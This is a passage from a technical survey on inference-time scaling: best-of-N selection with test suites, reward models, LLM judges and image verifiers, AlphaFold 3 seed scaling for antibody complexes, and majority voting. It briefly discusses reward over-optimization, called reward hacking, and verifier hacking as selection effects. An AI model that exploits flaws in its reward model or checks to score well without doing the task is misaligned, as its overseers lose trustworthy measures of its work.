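Tests can also reject correct programs. This matters little if wrong programs never pass, as with a proof checker, because the system can keep sampling until a correct proof passes. But if some wrong programs do pass, rejecting correct ones lowers the ceiling. In the example, the ceiling would drop from 69% to 53% if the suite also rejected half of the correct programs.

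### Weaker models and false positives

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling on models that are now long out of date. The researchers used HumanEval and MBPP, another set of simple programming tasks. Both come with a small set of tests, and both have an extended version, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with many more. The researchers drew at least 200 programs per task and model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They ran the extended tests on the programs that passed the original ones and counted those that failed as false positives.

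The weaker a model was on single attempts, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. This relationship was nearly linear across several model families, including Llama 3.1 and Cohere's Command models. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts would still have been less accurate than GPT-4o with one attempt.

Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile code that happens to pass. That may be true, but the formula predicts the same pattern without that assumption. If two models' wrong programs are equally likely to pass, wrong programs still make up a larger share of the passing programs for the model with the lower p.

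The effect came largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests. The researchers read ten false positives. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into integers, which the original tests missed because they contained only integers. Others failed on an empty list or were too slow on large inputs. A few of these failures are debatable, because the task descriptions often don't specify what should happen with an empty list.

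### How many attempts are worth making

The ceiling is constant for a single task, but across a set of tasks, the share of wrong programs among the accepted ones rises with the number of attempts. Easy tasks get a correct program within the first few attempts, so the remaining tasks are mostly hard ones, where a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong.

Of 100 hypothetical tasks, 80 have p = 0.9 and 20 have p = 0.01. All have f = 0.05. The score in the last column is one point for each correct program minus four for each wrong one, because a hidden bug can do more harm than a missing program.

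| Attempts allowed | Correct programs | Wrong programs accepted | No program accepted | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.2 | 1.4 | 26.4 | 66.6 |
| 2 | 79.2 | 2.4 | 18.4 | 69.8 |
| 5 | 80.4 | 4.8 | 14.7 | 61.1 |
| 20 | 81.9 | 12.2 | 5.9 | 33.1 |
| 100 | 82.9 | 17.0 | practically 0 | 14.7 |

Going from two attempts to 100 adds fewer than four correct programs and almost 15 wrong ones. Raw accuracy is highest at 100 attempts, but with this penalty for a bug, two attempts is the best choice.

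Stroebl and colleagues ran the same calculation on real samples from HumanEval, setting the penalty for a wrong program at between zero and eight times the value of a correct one. When the penalty was four times that value, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. At a high enough penalty the best number was zero, meaning the model was not worth using on these tasks. They treated computation as free, so these limits come entirely from the false positives.

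The result varies by model. False positives rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command families, so many more attempts were worthwhile for those families when bugs did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues found no explanation for the difference.

A better test suite lowers f directly, but someone has to write the extra tests, and real projects often have few to begin with. A language model can write them, but some of its tests will probably be wrong and reject good programs. A simpler remedy is to cap the number of attempts and return nothing if none of the programs passes. In the example, a cap of two loses about four correct programs.

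### Faulty tests and flattering scores

Some test suites are broken. A study that gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem found that 11.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite had *flaky* tests, which can pass a program on one run and fail the same program on the next. In two cases the cause was a Python set, a collection with no fixed order. Programs that didn't sort the items passed only when the items happened to come out in the expected order. Leaving out the issues with flaky tests gave similar overall results.

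On CodeContests, the tests sometimes rejected correct programs. Of 122 problems with known Python solutions, 35 had at least one supposedly correct solution that failed the tests. Some problems allow several right answers but the tests accept only one, and some test inputs break the rules of the problem. Repeated sampling on such a problem is partly a search for a program that happens to produce the outputs the tests expect.

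The remedy depends on the fault. Running a flaky test several times and requiring a pass each time filters out bad programs that pass by chance, but it takes more computation and rejects some good programs. It doesn't help when a test is missing, because a program with an untested bug passes every time.

Selecting for something other than correctness can also make the selected programs less correct. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared ten ways of improving generated code on four models, with limits of 4, 8 and 16 model calls. Best-of-N ranked samples partly by the results of a static analyzer, which looks for likely defects and style problems without running the code. The selected programs did well on several measures of quality that the ranking didn't include, but on both Gemma models, the share that passed hidden tests fell as the number of samples grew.

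The decline may have occurred because a larger pool gives such a ranking more chances to place a tidy wrong program above an untidy correct one. Alternatively, the models may have seen HumanEval+ solutions in training, so their most typical answer was often a memorised correct one. On programming contests held after the models were trained, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error. The decline therefore suggests a risk in using this kind of ranking on this kind of benchmark, but it is weak evidence about new problems.

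Kadam found a clearer case of a misleadingly good score in a method that repeatedly revises code in response to the analyzer's warnings. The method beat best-of-N only on the analyzer's warning counts, and a language model judge rated its code lower for every model. It also lost up to 9.94 percentage points of correctness on HumanEval+, even though it checked each revision against public tests.

### Why the highest score tends to be too high

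A reward model gives each output a score instead of a pass or a fail. That score is the output's true quality plus an error. An output can rank first because it is good or because its score is too high, so the top-ranked output's error tends to be positive even if errors average zero over all outputs.

If all the candidates are equally good, sampling more of them raises the top score without improving quality. When scoring errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, the top score is too high by an average of 1.0 points with 4 candidates, 1.8 with 16 and 2.5 with 100.

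If true quality varies as much as the errors do, the winner among 100 candidates scores about 3.5 points above average, with half of that from real quality and half from error. A perfect selector would gain 2.5 points of real quality, so this selector gets about 71% of the possible improvement. More samples still help here. Best-of-N gets worse with more samples only if the largest errors grow faster than the real differences between candidates.

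A reward model only approximates the real goal, so strong optimization against it can reduce true performance, as Stroebl and colleagues note, citing Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). This is usually called *over-optimization* or *reward hacking*. Huang and colleagues (2025) later gave a theory of it for best-of-N, in which a larger N provides better candidates but also increases the damage from the reward model's errors.

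The improvement often stops. In the 10,000-sample experiments on maths, selection by a reward model levelled off at around 100 samples, while coverage kept rising to above 95%.

### Competing tails

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain why the same method can improve, get worse or level off. Their analysis covers problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Best-of-N succeeds if the top-scoring correct output beats the top-scoring wrong one. Among N samples there are about pN correct outputs and (1 − p)N wrong ones. Both top scores rise as N grows, and the outcome depends on the upper tails of the two score distributions:

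- If the correct outputs' top score pulls ahead, accuracy approaches 100%.
- If the wrong outputs' top score pulls ahead, accuracy approaches zero.
- If neither pulls ahead, accuracy settles somewhere in between.

Accuracy can rise over the first few samples and fall later. Going from one sample to two improves accuracy whenever a random correct output outscores a random wrong one more than half the time, which depends on typical scores and hardly at all on extreme ones.

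The calculation is simplest if scores are normally distributed, with mean μc and standard deviation σc for correct outputs, and μw and σw for wrong ones. The highest of m draws from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ × √(2 ln m). Because √(2 ln m) grows without limit, the distribution with the larger standard deviation eventually produces the highest score, whatever the means. If the standard deviations are equal, the distribution with the higher mean does.

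Best-of-N improves and then deteriorates if μc is above μw but σw is above σc, so that wrong outputs have lower scores on average but more extreme ones. Setting the two top scores equal, and ignoring the difference between pN and (1 − p)N, gives the approximate turning point:

**N\* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)]**

For example, suppose half of a model's outputs are correct. Scores for correct outputs have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while scores for wrong outputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The formula gives N\* = e², or about 7. The table shows the exact accuracy for this case, calculated numerically.

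| Samples | Best-of-N with this reward model | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 61% | 75% |
| 4 | 64% | 94% |
| 8 | 64% | 99.6% |
| 32 | 56% | practically 100% |
| 100 | 45% | practically 100% |
| 1,000 | 21% | practically 100% |

An output with a score of 2 has a 69% chance of being correct, but the chance drops to 37% at a score of 4 and 12% at a score of 5. With 1,000 samples, the highest score is usually above 4, where most outputs are wrong. No score corresponds to a chance much above 69%, so this reward model limits accuracy much as an imperfect test suite does, but accuracy then falls below that limit as more samples are drawn.

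The turning point is very sensitive to the spread of the scores. Lowering σw from 1.5 to 1.25 moves it from about 7 samples to about 3,000. An experiment that stops at 100 samples could easily miss a later decline.

Selection errors also slow the drop in failures when correct outputs are more likely than incorrect ones to get very high scores. Yano and colleagues show that, with Gaussian scores and an imperfect reward model, the failure rate on a single problem falls only about as fast as a power of N, the number of samples, rather than exponentially as it does under oracle selection.

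To see which case is common, they used six reward models to score 10,000 existing samples for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct outputs had higher average scores across the settings, but wrong outputs often had larger variance, and this combination leads to a late decline. Some of the measured curves rose slowly, some levelled off and some fell, and the gap to oracle selection often widened as N grew.

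### Stopping early, or voting among the winners

To avoid the late decline, Yano and colleagues propose a rule for stopping before it begins, which needs no answer key. As the scores come in, a program fits two overlapping normal distributions to them, treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct outputs, and estimates N\*. Sampling stops if the distribution with the lower mean has the larger spread and the number of samples has passed N\*.

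The main results are for the reward model most prone to reward hacking. On the data where accuracy declined with N, the stopping rule was more accurate than ordinary best-of-N and used far fewer samples. Where accuracy kept rising with N, the rule gave no improvement, and stopping early can only reduce accuracy there.

The rule also never stops before 32 samples, because the approximation is poor for small numbers. In the example above, accuracy would already have dropped from 64% to 56% by then. If a reward model scores wrong answers higher on average, the rule treats them as the correct group.

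*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) examines cases where best-of-N accuracy levels off. On one multiple-choice maths question, Qwen2.5-3B was right 30% of the time. Selecting answers with a reward model raised its accuracy, but it stayed below 80% even for large N. On about 175 of 500 questions, best-of-64 succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time, so whether the user got a correct answer still depended on luck.

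Their method draws many small random subsets from the N outputs, finds the highest-scoring output in each, and returns the answer that wins most often. A single overrated output then wins only in the subsets that contain it. With 128 samples on MATH-500, the method beat best-of-N by 2.5 to 11.4 percentage points across six pairs of models. It did better in 25 of the 30 setups they tested.

The extra computation is negligible, but the method needs short final answers that it can count, so it doesn't suit essays or most code. It also returns the most frequent winner nearly every time, whether that answer is right or wrong. When it's wrong, the system nearly always fails on a question that ordinary best-of-N would sometimes have got right.

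### Accepting the least bad output

Ordinary best-of-N always returns a candidate, even if all of them are bad. Most reward models learn from comparisons between two outputs, so they can rank candidates but have no natural threshold for a good enough output.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, trained a reward model that does have such a point. In its training data, a simulated rater could reject both outputs, which fixes zero as the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable scores. A very small Gemma model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a separate sentiment classifier's score served as the true quality.

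They then ran best-of-N on 1,000 new prompts. As N went from 1 to 32, the average true quality of the selected outputs rose, but the number of unacceptable outputs that the reward model scored as acceptable also rose, from 104 to 210.

Both trends can hold at once because prompts differ. On most prompts, more samples produce a better review. On a hard prompt, nearly every sample is bad, and drawing more makes it more likely that one gets a positive score by mistake. If each bad output independently has a 5% chance of this, there is an 81% chance that it happens to at least one of 32. The effect doesn't show in the average because improvements on the other prompts outweigh it.

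The remedy is to raise the threshold with the number of samples, N. Rho and Lee collected scores from hard prompts and, for each N, set the threshold so that the best of N outputs would exceed it as rarely as a single output exceeds zero. The resulting thresholds were 0.26 for 4 samples, 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32. The system draws 16 samples, stops if the best one clears the threshold, and otherwise draws 16 more. If none of the 32 clears the threshold, the system can abstain or pass the request to a person.

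This reduced the accepted bad outputs from 210 to 63, while average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1. That small drop probably understates the loss of good outputs. Rho and Lee also report that the share of accepted outputs that were truly acceptable rose from 88.0% to 94.3%. Combined with the counts, these percentages imply that the system accepted about a third fewer good outputs. But they also imply more than 1,000 accepted outputs from 1,000 prompts, so the counts and percentages can't both come from the same test, and the size of the loss is uncertain. Any threshold strict enough to reject most bad outputs will also reject some good ones.

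With a threshold of zero, the system stops at the first output that looks acceptable. This made generation over 22% faster on average but removed most of the protection.

### Judges that give the same score to everything

A selector can fail to pick the best candidate even when it doesn't score a worse one higher. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. The scores took only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt were tied. When candidates tie for the top score, the system has to choose among them at random.

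Selecting responses by these scores gave 21.0% of the improvement over random selection that perfect selection would have given. It picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

The usual check on a judge, which correlates its scores with reference scores across all responses, would not have revealed this. That correlation was 0.47, but within prompts it was only 0.27. The overall correlation was higher because most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, and the judge's scores reflected which prompts had generally worse responses. This does not help in choosing between responses to the same prompt.

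A judge model can often detect a difference between two responses even when it gives them the same score. In a test on 7,000 pairs, Landesberg asked GPT-5 which of two responses was better instead of having it score each one separately. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately bad response, which raised both results somewhat.

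However, comparing every pair takes 6 judgments for four candidates and 496 for 32. When Landesberg compared all pairs among four candidates and accounted for the tokens used, pairwise judging did worse than scoring each candidate separately, both for GPT-5 and for a smaller judge.

A better judge may be the simpler remedy. On a shared set of 500 prompts, where each judge scored candidates separately, selection with GPT-5.2 achieved 69.4% of the possible improvement, compared with 47.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 18.6% for Llama-3.3-70B. But most of these candidates came from different models or different instructions. Best-of-N usually draws repeated samples from a single model, and in a pilot that did this, selection achieved only 2.2%. The pilot had just 24 prompts, but candidates from one model are probably more alike and so harder to rank.

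### Image selectors that reward one quality at the expense of others

The same problem occurs in image generation, where researchers call it *verifier hacking*. In *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025) generated 390 images for each of 200 prompts and kept the best according to one of three automatic scores. The aesthetic score rates visual appeal and ignores the prompt. CLIPScore measures how well the image matches the prompt, and ImageReward predicts human preference.

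| Selection | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | 6.06 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Best of 390 by aesthetic score | 7.19 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Best of 390 by CLIPScore | 5.83 | 0.80 | 1.09 |
| Best of 390 by ImageReward | 6.11 | 0.72 | 1.52 |
| Best of 390 by average rank on all three | 6.53 | 0.75 | 1.28 |

Selecting for visual appeal made images prettier but less faithful to the prompt. Most of this loss had already occurred with 54 images, when CLIPScore had fallen to 0.68. Averaging the ranks improved all three scores, but each by much less than selecting for that score alone. None of these scores is a true measure of quality, so the last row shows only that none of the three got worse as another improved.

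Some selectors can't detect a particular kind of mistake. On prompts that specify where objects should be, choosing the best of 195 images by ImageReward raised accuracy only from 0.26 to 0.27. LLaVA-OneVision, a much larger model that can reason about images, raised it to 0.36. However, LLaVA-OneVision takes 500 milliseconds to check an image, compared with 25 for ImageReward and about 800 to generate the image. ImageReward was slightly better on colours, shapes and textures, so Riise and colleagues suggest keeping the slower selector for prompts that need it.

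Selectors can also misjudge unfamiliar types of images. Horstmann, Clouser and Khezeli (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation*, adapted an image generator to produce infrared pictures, but many looked like ordinary black-and-white photographs. In one example, standard CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore, scored the less realistic of two pictures higher. The researchers retrained CLIP to tell real infrared images from black-and-white ones. Using it to choose among 12 candidates reduced a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 74.58 to 66.74.

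The retraining needed real infrared images with captions, which are scarce. The selected images were compared with unselected ones, so the comparison doesn't show whether the retrained selector did better than standard CLIP would have with the same 12 candidates.

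## AlphaFold 3 and antibodies: a thousand seeds per structure

AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs released in 2024, predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together in three dimensions. It generates several candidate structures for each input and ranks them by its own confidence scores. Even when DeepMind ran it with as many as 1,000 random seeds per antibody structure, many of the predictions were wrong.

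### What a seed changes

AlphaFold 3 takes as input the amino-acid sequence of each protein and alignments of related sequences. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (Pazienza, 2026) describes how the model processes this input. A large network called the trunk turns it into numerical descriptions of each amino acid and each pair of amino acids. A diffusion module then starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step until a structure remains. Finally, a confidence head estimates how accurate that structure is.

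A *seed* is the number that starts the program's random number generator. By default, AlphaFold 3 generates five structures per seed, so a thousand seeds give 5,000 candidates. Its main output is the structure with the highest ranking score across all seeds.

The same seed can still give different outputs on different hardware. Pazienza ran AlphaFold 3 on 60 proteins, each paired with a small molecule, using the same five seeds on two generations of Google's TPU chips. The top-ranked candidate differed between chips in 18.0% of the 300 predictions, probably because the two best candidates often had almost equal scores and rounding differences swapped them. But changing the chip switched the top-ranked structure between correct and incorrect in under 4% of predictions, while changing the seed did so in about 10%.

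### How antibodies bind, and how DockQ scores a prediction

An antibody is an immune protein that binds to a particular target, its *antigen*. Six flexible loops form the binding surface, or three in a nanobody, a smaller relative of the antibody. The H3 loop varies the most and usually makes the most contacts with the antigen. A correct prediction has to put these loops against the right patch of the antigen, at the right angle.

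For many pairs of proteins, the alignments contain clues about where the proteins touch. When the two evolve together, a mutation on one side of the contact tends to accompany a matching mutation on the other. Antibodies and antigens lack this signal because every B cell, the type of cell that makes antibodies, has its own shuffled and heavily mutated antibody sequence, according to lecture notes from Princeton University (2026). The notes also report that extra seeds didn't improve predictions for other kinds of molecules.

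Researchers usually grade these predictions with *DockQ*, a score from 0 to 1 that compares a predicted complex with the experimental structure:

**DockQ = [F + 1/(1 + (L/8.5)²) + 1/(1 + (I/1.5)²)] / 3**

F is the share of the real contacts between the two proteins that the prediction reproduces. L is the root-mean-square error in the position of the smaller protein after the larger one is aligned with the experimental structure, and I is the root-mean-square error for the parts of both proteins near the contact. L and I are measured in ångströms (1 Å = 0.1 nanometres). A prediction with half of the real contacts, L = 8.5 and I = 1.5 scores 0.5.

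| DockQ | Grade |
|---|---|
| Below 0.23 | Incorrect |
| 0.23 to 0.49 | Acceptable |
| 0.49 to 0.80 | Medium |
| 0.80 or more | High |

A prediction normally counts as a success if it scores at least 0.23. Gaudreault, Sulea and Corbeil (2025), in *AI-augmented physics-based docking for antibody-antigen complex prediction*, consider that score good enough for finding roughly where an antibody binds, but require at least 0.49 for redesigning the antibody.

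### One seed and a thousand seeds

DeepMind's 2024 paper reported success on about 60% of antibody complexes with 1,000 seeds. In *What does AlphaFold3 learn about antigen and nanobody docking*, Hitawala and Gray (2025) took the top-ranked structure from a single seed. For antibodies, 38.1% of these predictions were successful and 11.0% were highly accurate. For nanobodies, the figures were 31.4% and 11.4%.

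The two results come from different sets of complexes. DeepMind used 65 clusters of similar interfaces, from structures released between May 2022 and January 2023. Hitawala and Gray built their set from structures released after AlphaFold 3's training cutoff in September 2021 and used different rules to remove near-duplicates. They also used the public AlphaFold 3 server, whose daily limit kept them to three seeds per complex.

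Success rates depend heavily on the test set. Gaudreault and colleagues measured 47% on 81 complexes with five seeds, based on the five highest-ranked structures. Rajagopal, Spina and colleagues (2026), in *ProteinDock*, measured 54% on 50 recent complexes with at most five seeds. Success with few seeds thus ranges from 38% to 54%, so the extra 999 seeds can't account for all of the 22-point gap between 38.1% and 60%. More seeds do help on a fixed test set. According to EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with*, part of an online course, the top-ranked antibody structures were still improving at 1,000 seeds.

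Rajagopal and colleagues also compared antibodies with other proteins on a standard docking benchmark. AlphaFold 3 with one seed succeeded on 14 of 26 antibody targets (53.8%) and 186 of 244 others (76.2%). A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.019), but with only 26 antibody targets, the true antibody success rate could be from about 35% to 71%. Version 5 of this benchmark dates from 2015, so AlphaFold 3 may have trained on many of the complexes and may do worse on new ones of both kinds. The antibody interfaces in the study were more polar than the others and smaller, with a median of 24 residues (amino acids) against 32.

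### The best sample and the top-ranked sample

Scoring every sample against the experimental structure shows whether a failure came from generating the candidates or from ranking them.

*Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes* (Fromm, Ludaic and Elofsson, 2026) generated 200 structures for each of 110 complexes that were absent from the training data, with five structures from each of 40 seeds. With one AlphaFold 3 sample, the average DockQ was 0.29. With 200, the best sample averaged 0.52 but the top-ranked one averaged only 0.37, so choosing by AlphaFold 3's own ranking gave about a third of the possible improvement. For Boltz-1 and Chai-1, the average for the structure ranked highest by the model itself rose only from 0.12 to 0.14 with the extra samples.

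The best sample improved roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples. For AlphaFold 3, each doubling improved the best sample by about 0.03 and the top-ranked sample by an average of 0.01. New seeds also produced more varied structures than extra diffusion samples from the same seed, so 200 seeds with one sample each would probably do better than 40 seeds with five each.

Results varied widely between complexes, which the average doesn't show. Nearly all 200 structures were right for some complexes and wrong for others, though a few of the latter had some good structures. The remaining complexes had many good and many bad structures, so ranking can make the most difference there. AlphaFold 3 did better than the other models mainly because it had more complexes for which nearly all structures were right.

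When AlphaFold 3 fails, it has often attached a well-formed antibody to the wrong part of the antigen. In tests by Hitawala and Gray, 96.9% of highly accurate complexes had an H3 loop within 1.5 Å of the experimental one, so getting the loop right is close to a requirement for a very good prediction. But only 27.8% of the predictions with such a loop were highly accurate overall.

### Newer models with hundreds of seeds

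AlphaFold 3's results date from 2024 and 2025. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026), from the OpenDDE Project at Aureka AI Research, introduced an open model, OpenDDE, and reported success rates for its top-ranked and best samples. The last two columns of the table, calculated from those rates, divide the failures by cause.

| Antibody test set | Top-ranked sample succeeds | No sample succeeds | A good sample exists but ranks too low |
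|---|---|---|---|
| FoldBench-AB | 70.0% | 18.1% | 11.9% |
| 2026ARK-AB | 66.4% | 19.9% | 13.7% |
| PXMeter-AB | 51.0% | 34.1% | 14.9% |

Ranking errors account for 30% to 41% of the failures. On the 164 newly released complexes in the 2026ARK-AB set, the next-best model, ESMFold2, succeeded 51.0% of the time.

More seeds mainly reduce the failures in which no sample succeeds. On FoldBench-AB, the success rate of OpenDDE's best sample rose from about 66% with one seed to over 90% with hundreds. On 2026ARK-AB, it rose from about 67% to nearly 90%. If the failures on FoldBench-AB followed a power law in the number of seeds over that range, each doubling removed about 14% of the remaining failures. Failures on hard maths problems decline similarly slowly.

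The top-ranked sample improved much less. The share of complexes whose top-ranked sample had a DockQ above 0.8 rose from about 28% to 34% on FoldBench-AB and from 35% to 38% on 2026ARK-AB. The rates for the best sample apparently use a looser cut-off, probably 0.23, so the gap between 34% and 90% greatly overstates how common ranking errors are. Still, ranking errors probably cause a growing share of failures as seeds are added. If top-ranked success on FoldBench-AB stayed at 70% while 90% of complexes had a good sample, two thirds of the failures would be ranking errors.

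IsoDDE, a proprietary model from Isomorphic Labs, seems to benefit more from extra seeds. Isomorphic Labs (2026) tested it on 334 antibody complexes with little similarity to the training data and counted a prediction as successful only if its DockQ was above 0.8. The trade-press article *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine* reports success rates of 39% for IsoDDE, 17% for AlphaFold 3 and 2% for Boltz-2, and says IsoDDE reached 59% with 1,000 seeds. If these rates are for the top-ranked structure, either IsoDDE is much better than OpenDDE at recognising its best samples, or it produces good ones often enough that ranking matters less. Isomorphic Labs has disclosed little about how the model works, so outsiders can't easily find out which.

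### Why the confidence score picks the wrong structure

AlphaFold's confidence in a complex depends mainly on the *predicted aligned error*. For each pair of residues, the model estimates the error in one residue's position when the predicted and true structures are aligned on the other. A formula combines these estimates into two scores, pTM for the whole complex and ipTM for the contact between the proteins. Fromm and colleagues use a ranking confidence of 0.2 × pTM + 0.8 × ipTM.

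This confidence correlated with DockQ at 0.80 across all complexes, but at only 0.28 on average among structures of the same complex. It therefore indicates quite well which complexes the model predicts accurately, but is poor at choosing between candidate structures for one complex. The language-model judge that scored chatbot responses showed a similar pattern.

For one complex, 8HIT, AlphaFold 3 placed the antibody in very different positions in two structures, one good (DockQ 0.690) and one bad (0.040). The predicted errors for the two structures were almost identical, differing by an average of 1.03 Å, although their true errors differed by 13.24 Å.

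To test whether the ranking formula also contributed, Fromm and colleagues replaced the model's error estimates with the true errors. The selected structures then had an average DockQ of 0.511, compared with 0.375 using the model's own estimates and 0.544 for perfect selection. Correct error estimates would therefore recover about 80% of the DockQ lost through imperfect ranking. Two newer formulas that use the model's own estimates, pDockQ2 and ipSAE, did slightly worse than the standard one.

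At least one apparent ranking error was probably a fault in the benchmark. AlphaFold 3 gave high confidence to structures of the complex 8U3S that had low DockQ scores, but the reference structure seems to show an arrangement of the molecules that doesn't occur in nature.

### Adding physics

Physics-based programs estimate the energy of a complex from forces between its atoms, which provides a way to assess structures without relying on AlphaFold's confidence. Rajagopal and colleagues first tried redocking AlphaFold 3's structures with one such program, Rosetta. The success rate stayed at 54%, and several variants lowered it.

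This is probably because Rosetta searched only near its starting point. When the researchers shifted antibodies by up to 8 Å and rotated them by up to 15 degrees from their true positions, the procedure recovered at least 93% of the test complexes. At 12 Å and 20 degrees, it recovered 53%. An antibody on the wrong side of the antigen is much too far away for the procedure to correct.

Using the energy only to choose between structures was more promising. The researchers took the top-ranked structures from AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 and kept the one with the better binding energy. The success rate rose from 54% to 60% (from 27 to 30 of the 50 complexes), a change too small to rule out chance (p = 0.25). Rescoring AlphaFold 3's own samples this way didn't help, so the gain, if real, depended on having candidates from a second model, even though Boltz-2 alone succeeded on only 32%.

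Energy may be more useful for deciding which predictions to trust. Hitawala and Gray combined it with AlphaFold 3's confidence near the contact to separate correct from incorrect complexes. The combination scored 0.985, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.875 for confidence alone and 0.861 for energy alone. They chose the cut-offs on the same complexes they used to measure the result, so the filter will probably do worse on new ones. The filter can only reject bad structures, so a good one still has to be among the samples.

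Physics-based docking was less successful than AlphaFold 3. Gaudreault and colleagues generated candidates with docking programs and used AlphaFold 2 to help rank them. This method succeeded on up to 35% of complexes, compared with 47% for AlphaFold 3, even though the docking programs received the antigen's real backbone and AlphaFold 3 received only sequences.

### Hints from experiments and altered alignments

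Information about the binding site has a much larger effect. Rajagopal and colleagues ran the docking program HADDOCK on a small set of antibody complexes, starting from experimental structures of the separate proteins. It succeeded on none without information about the interface and on 78.6% when given the contacting residues. The 78.6% is an upper limit, because the hints came from the correct answer. Laboratory experiments usually locate the site less precisely, so *Improved prediction of antibody and their complexes with clustered generative modelling ensembles* tests HADDOCK both with the exact contact surfaces and with a broader region of the antigen. Such a hint helps with both causes of failure, since it directs the search to the right area and rules out candidates elsewhere.

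Changing the input alignments can also help a model produce good structures. AlphaFold 3's licence doesn't allow the necessary modifications, so Fromm and colleagues tested this on AlphaFold 2.3. Randomly masking 15% of the alignment columns made single samples worse, lowering their average DockQ from 0.163 to 0.138. But with many samples, masking gave the best structures of the five AlphaFold 2.3 versions they compared, because the samples were more varied. Finding the best structure still depends on the confidence score, and for AlphaFold 2.3, too, the top-ranked sample improved much less than the best one.

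## Majority voting when the model repeats the same wrong answer

When questions have short final answers, one of several sampled answers can be chosen without a test suite, reward model or confidence score. *Self-consistency*, or majority voting, samples several answers and returns the most common one, even if it has less than half of the votes. This works well when the wrong answers differ from each other, so that the right answer gets the most votes. If the model repeats the same wrong answer more often than it gives the right one, drawing more samples makes voting more likely to return a wrong answer.

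### Where the vote ends up

Suppose a model gives each possible answer to a question with some fixed probability.

1. As the number of samples N grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability.
2. The most likely answer therefore pulls ahead, and its chance of winning the vote tends to one (leaving aside exact ties).
3. Accuracy on that question tends to one if the most likely answer is right, and to zero if it is wrong.

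Averaging over questions gives the limit:

**accuracy of voting as N grows → share of inputs on which the right answer is the model's most likely answer**

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls the share of inputs on which the model's most common answer is correct the modal ceiling. One minus this share is the failure floor for voting. It's usually much higher than the floor under oracle selection, which includes only the inputs the model never gets right.

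Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and gives wrong answers that all differ the other 15% of the time. The middle column of the table shows how often a vote picks the correct answer. The last column shows how often it does so when the repeated wrong answer's 45% is instead spread evenly over nine wrong answers, with 5% each.

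| Samples | 45% on one wrong answer | 45% over nine wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 45% | 67% |
| 25 | 39% | 99% |
| 100 | 29% | practically 100% |
| 1,000 | 4% | practically 100% |

Both columns have a success rate p of 0.4, and therefore a pass@5 of 92%, but their wrong answers are distributed differently. In the middle column, five votes do slightly better than one because they are already enough to outvote the scattered wrong answers, which make up 15% of samples. The repeated wrong answer's lead over the correct answer, 45% to 40%, takes far more votes to show.

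*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that an answer with a 20% share can win the vote if the other answers all differ. A dolphin problem in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is similar. The right answer is 25%, and of the first seven answers printed from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, three are 25 and the other four are 24.75, 24.7, 24.73 and 24.72. A vote among the seven gives the right answer, although most of them are wrong.

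Predicting the accuracy of majority voting requires keeping the answers themselves, because marking each sample as right or wrong doesn't record whether the wrong answers agree. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives the example of 20 responses, eight of them with the same correct answer. That answer wins the vote if the other twelve responses all differ, but loses if they all agree.

The number of samples needed depends on the gap in probability between the two most likely answers. With N samples, the most likely answer's expected lead grows in proportion to N, but random variation in that lead grows only with the square root of N. The number of samples needed is therefore roughly proportional to 1/gap², so halving the gap quadruples the number needed. Most questions have a wide gap, so the average accuracy of voting levels off early. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*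 (2022) observed this levelling off while pass@k kept improving.

### What unlimited votes would achieve

In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) estimated the limit for 11 open-weight models from at least 80 answers per question. The table shows four of these models. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Model | AIME 2025, one answer → limit | GPQA Diamond, one answer → limit | MATH-500, one answer → limit |
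|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B (medium) | 74.4% → 90.0% | 64.2% → 72.2% | 92.8% → 96.0% |
| MetaStone-S1-32B | 74.7% → 80.0% | 67.0% → 70.7% | 94.7% → 95.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 64.3% → 83.3% | 65.8% → 72.7% | 87.8% → 94.4% |
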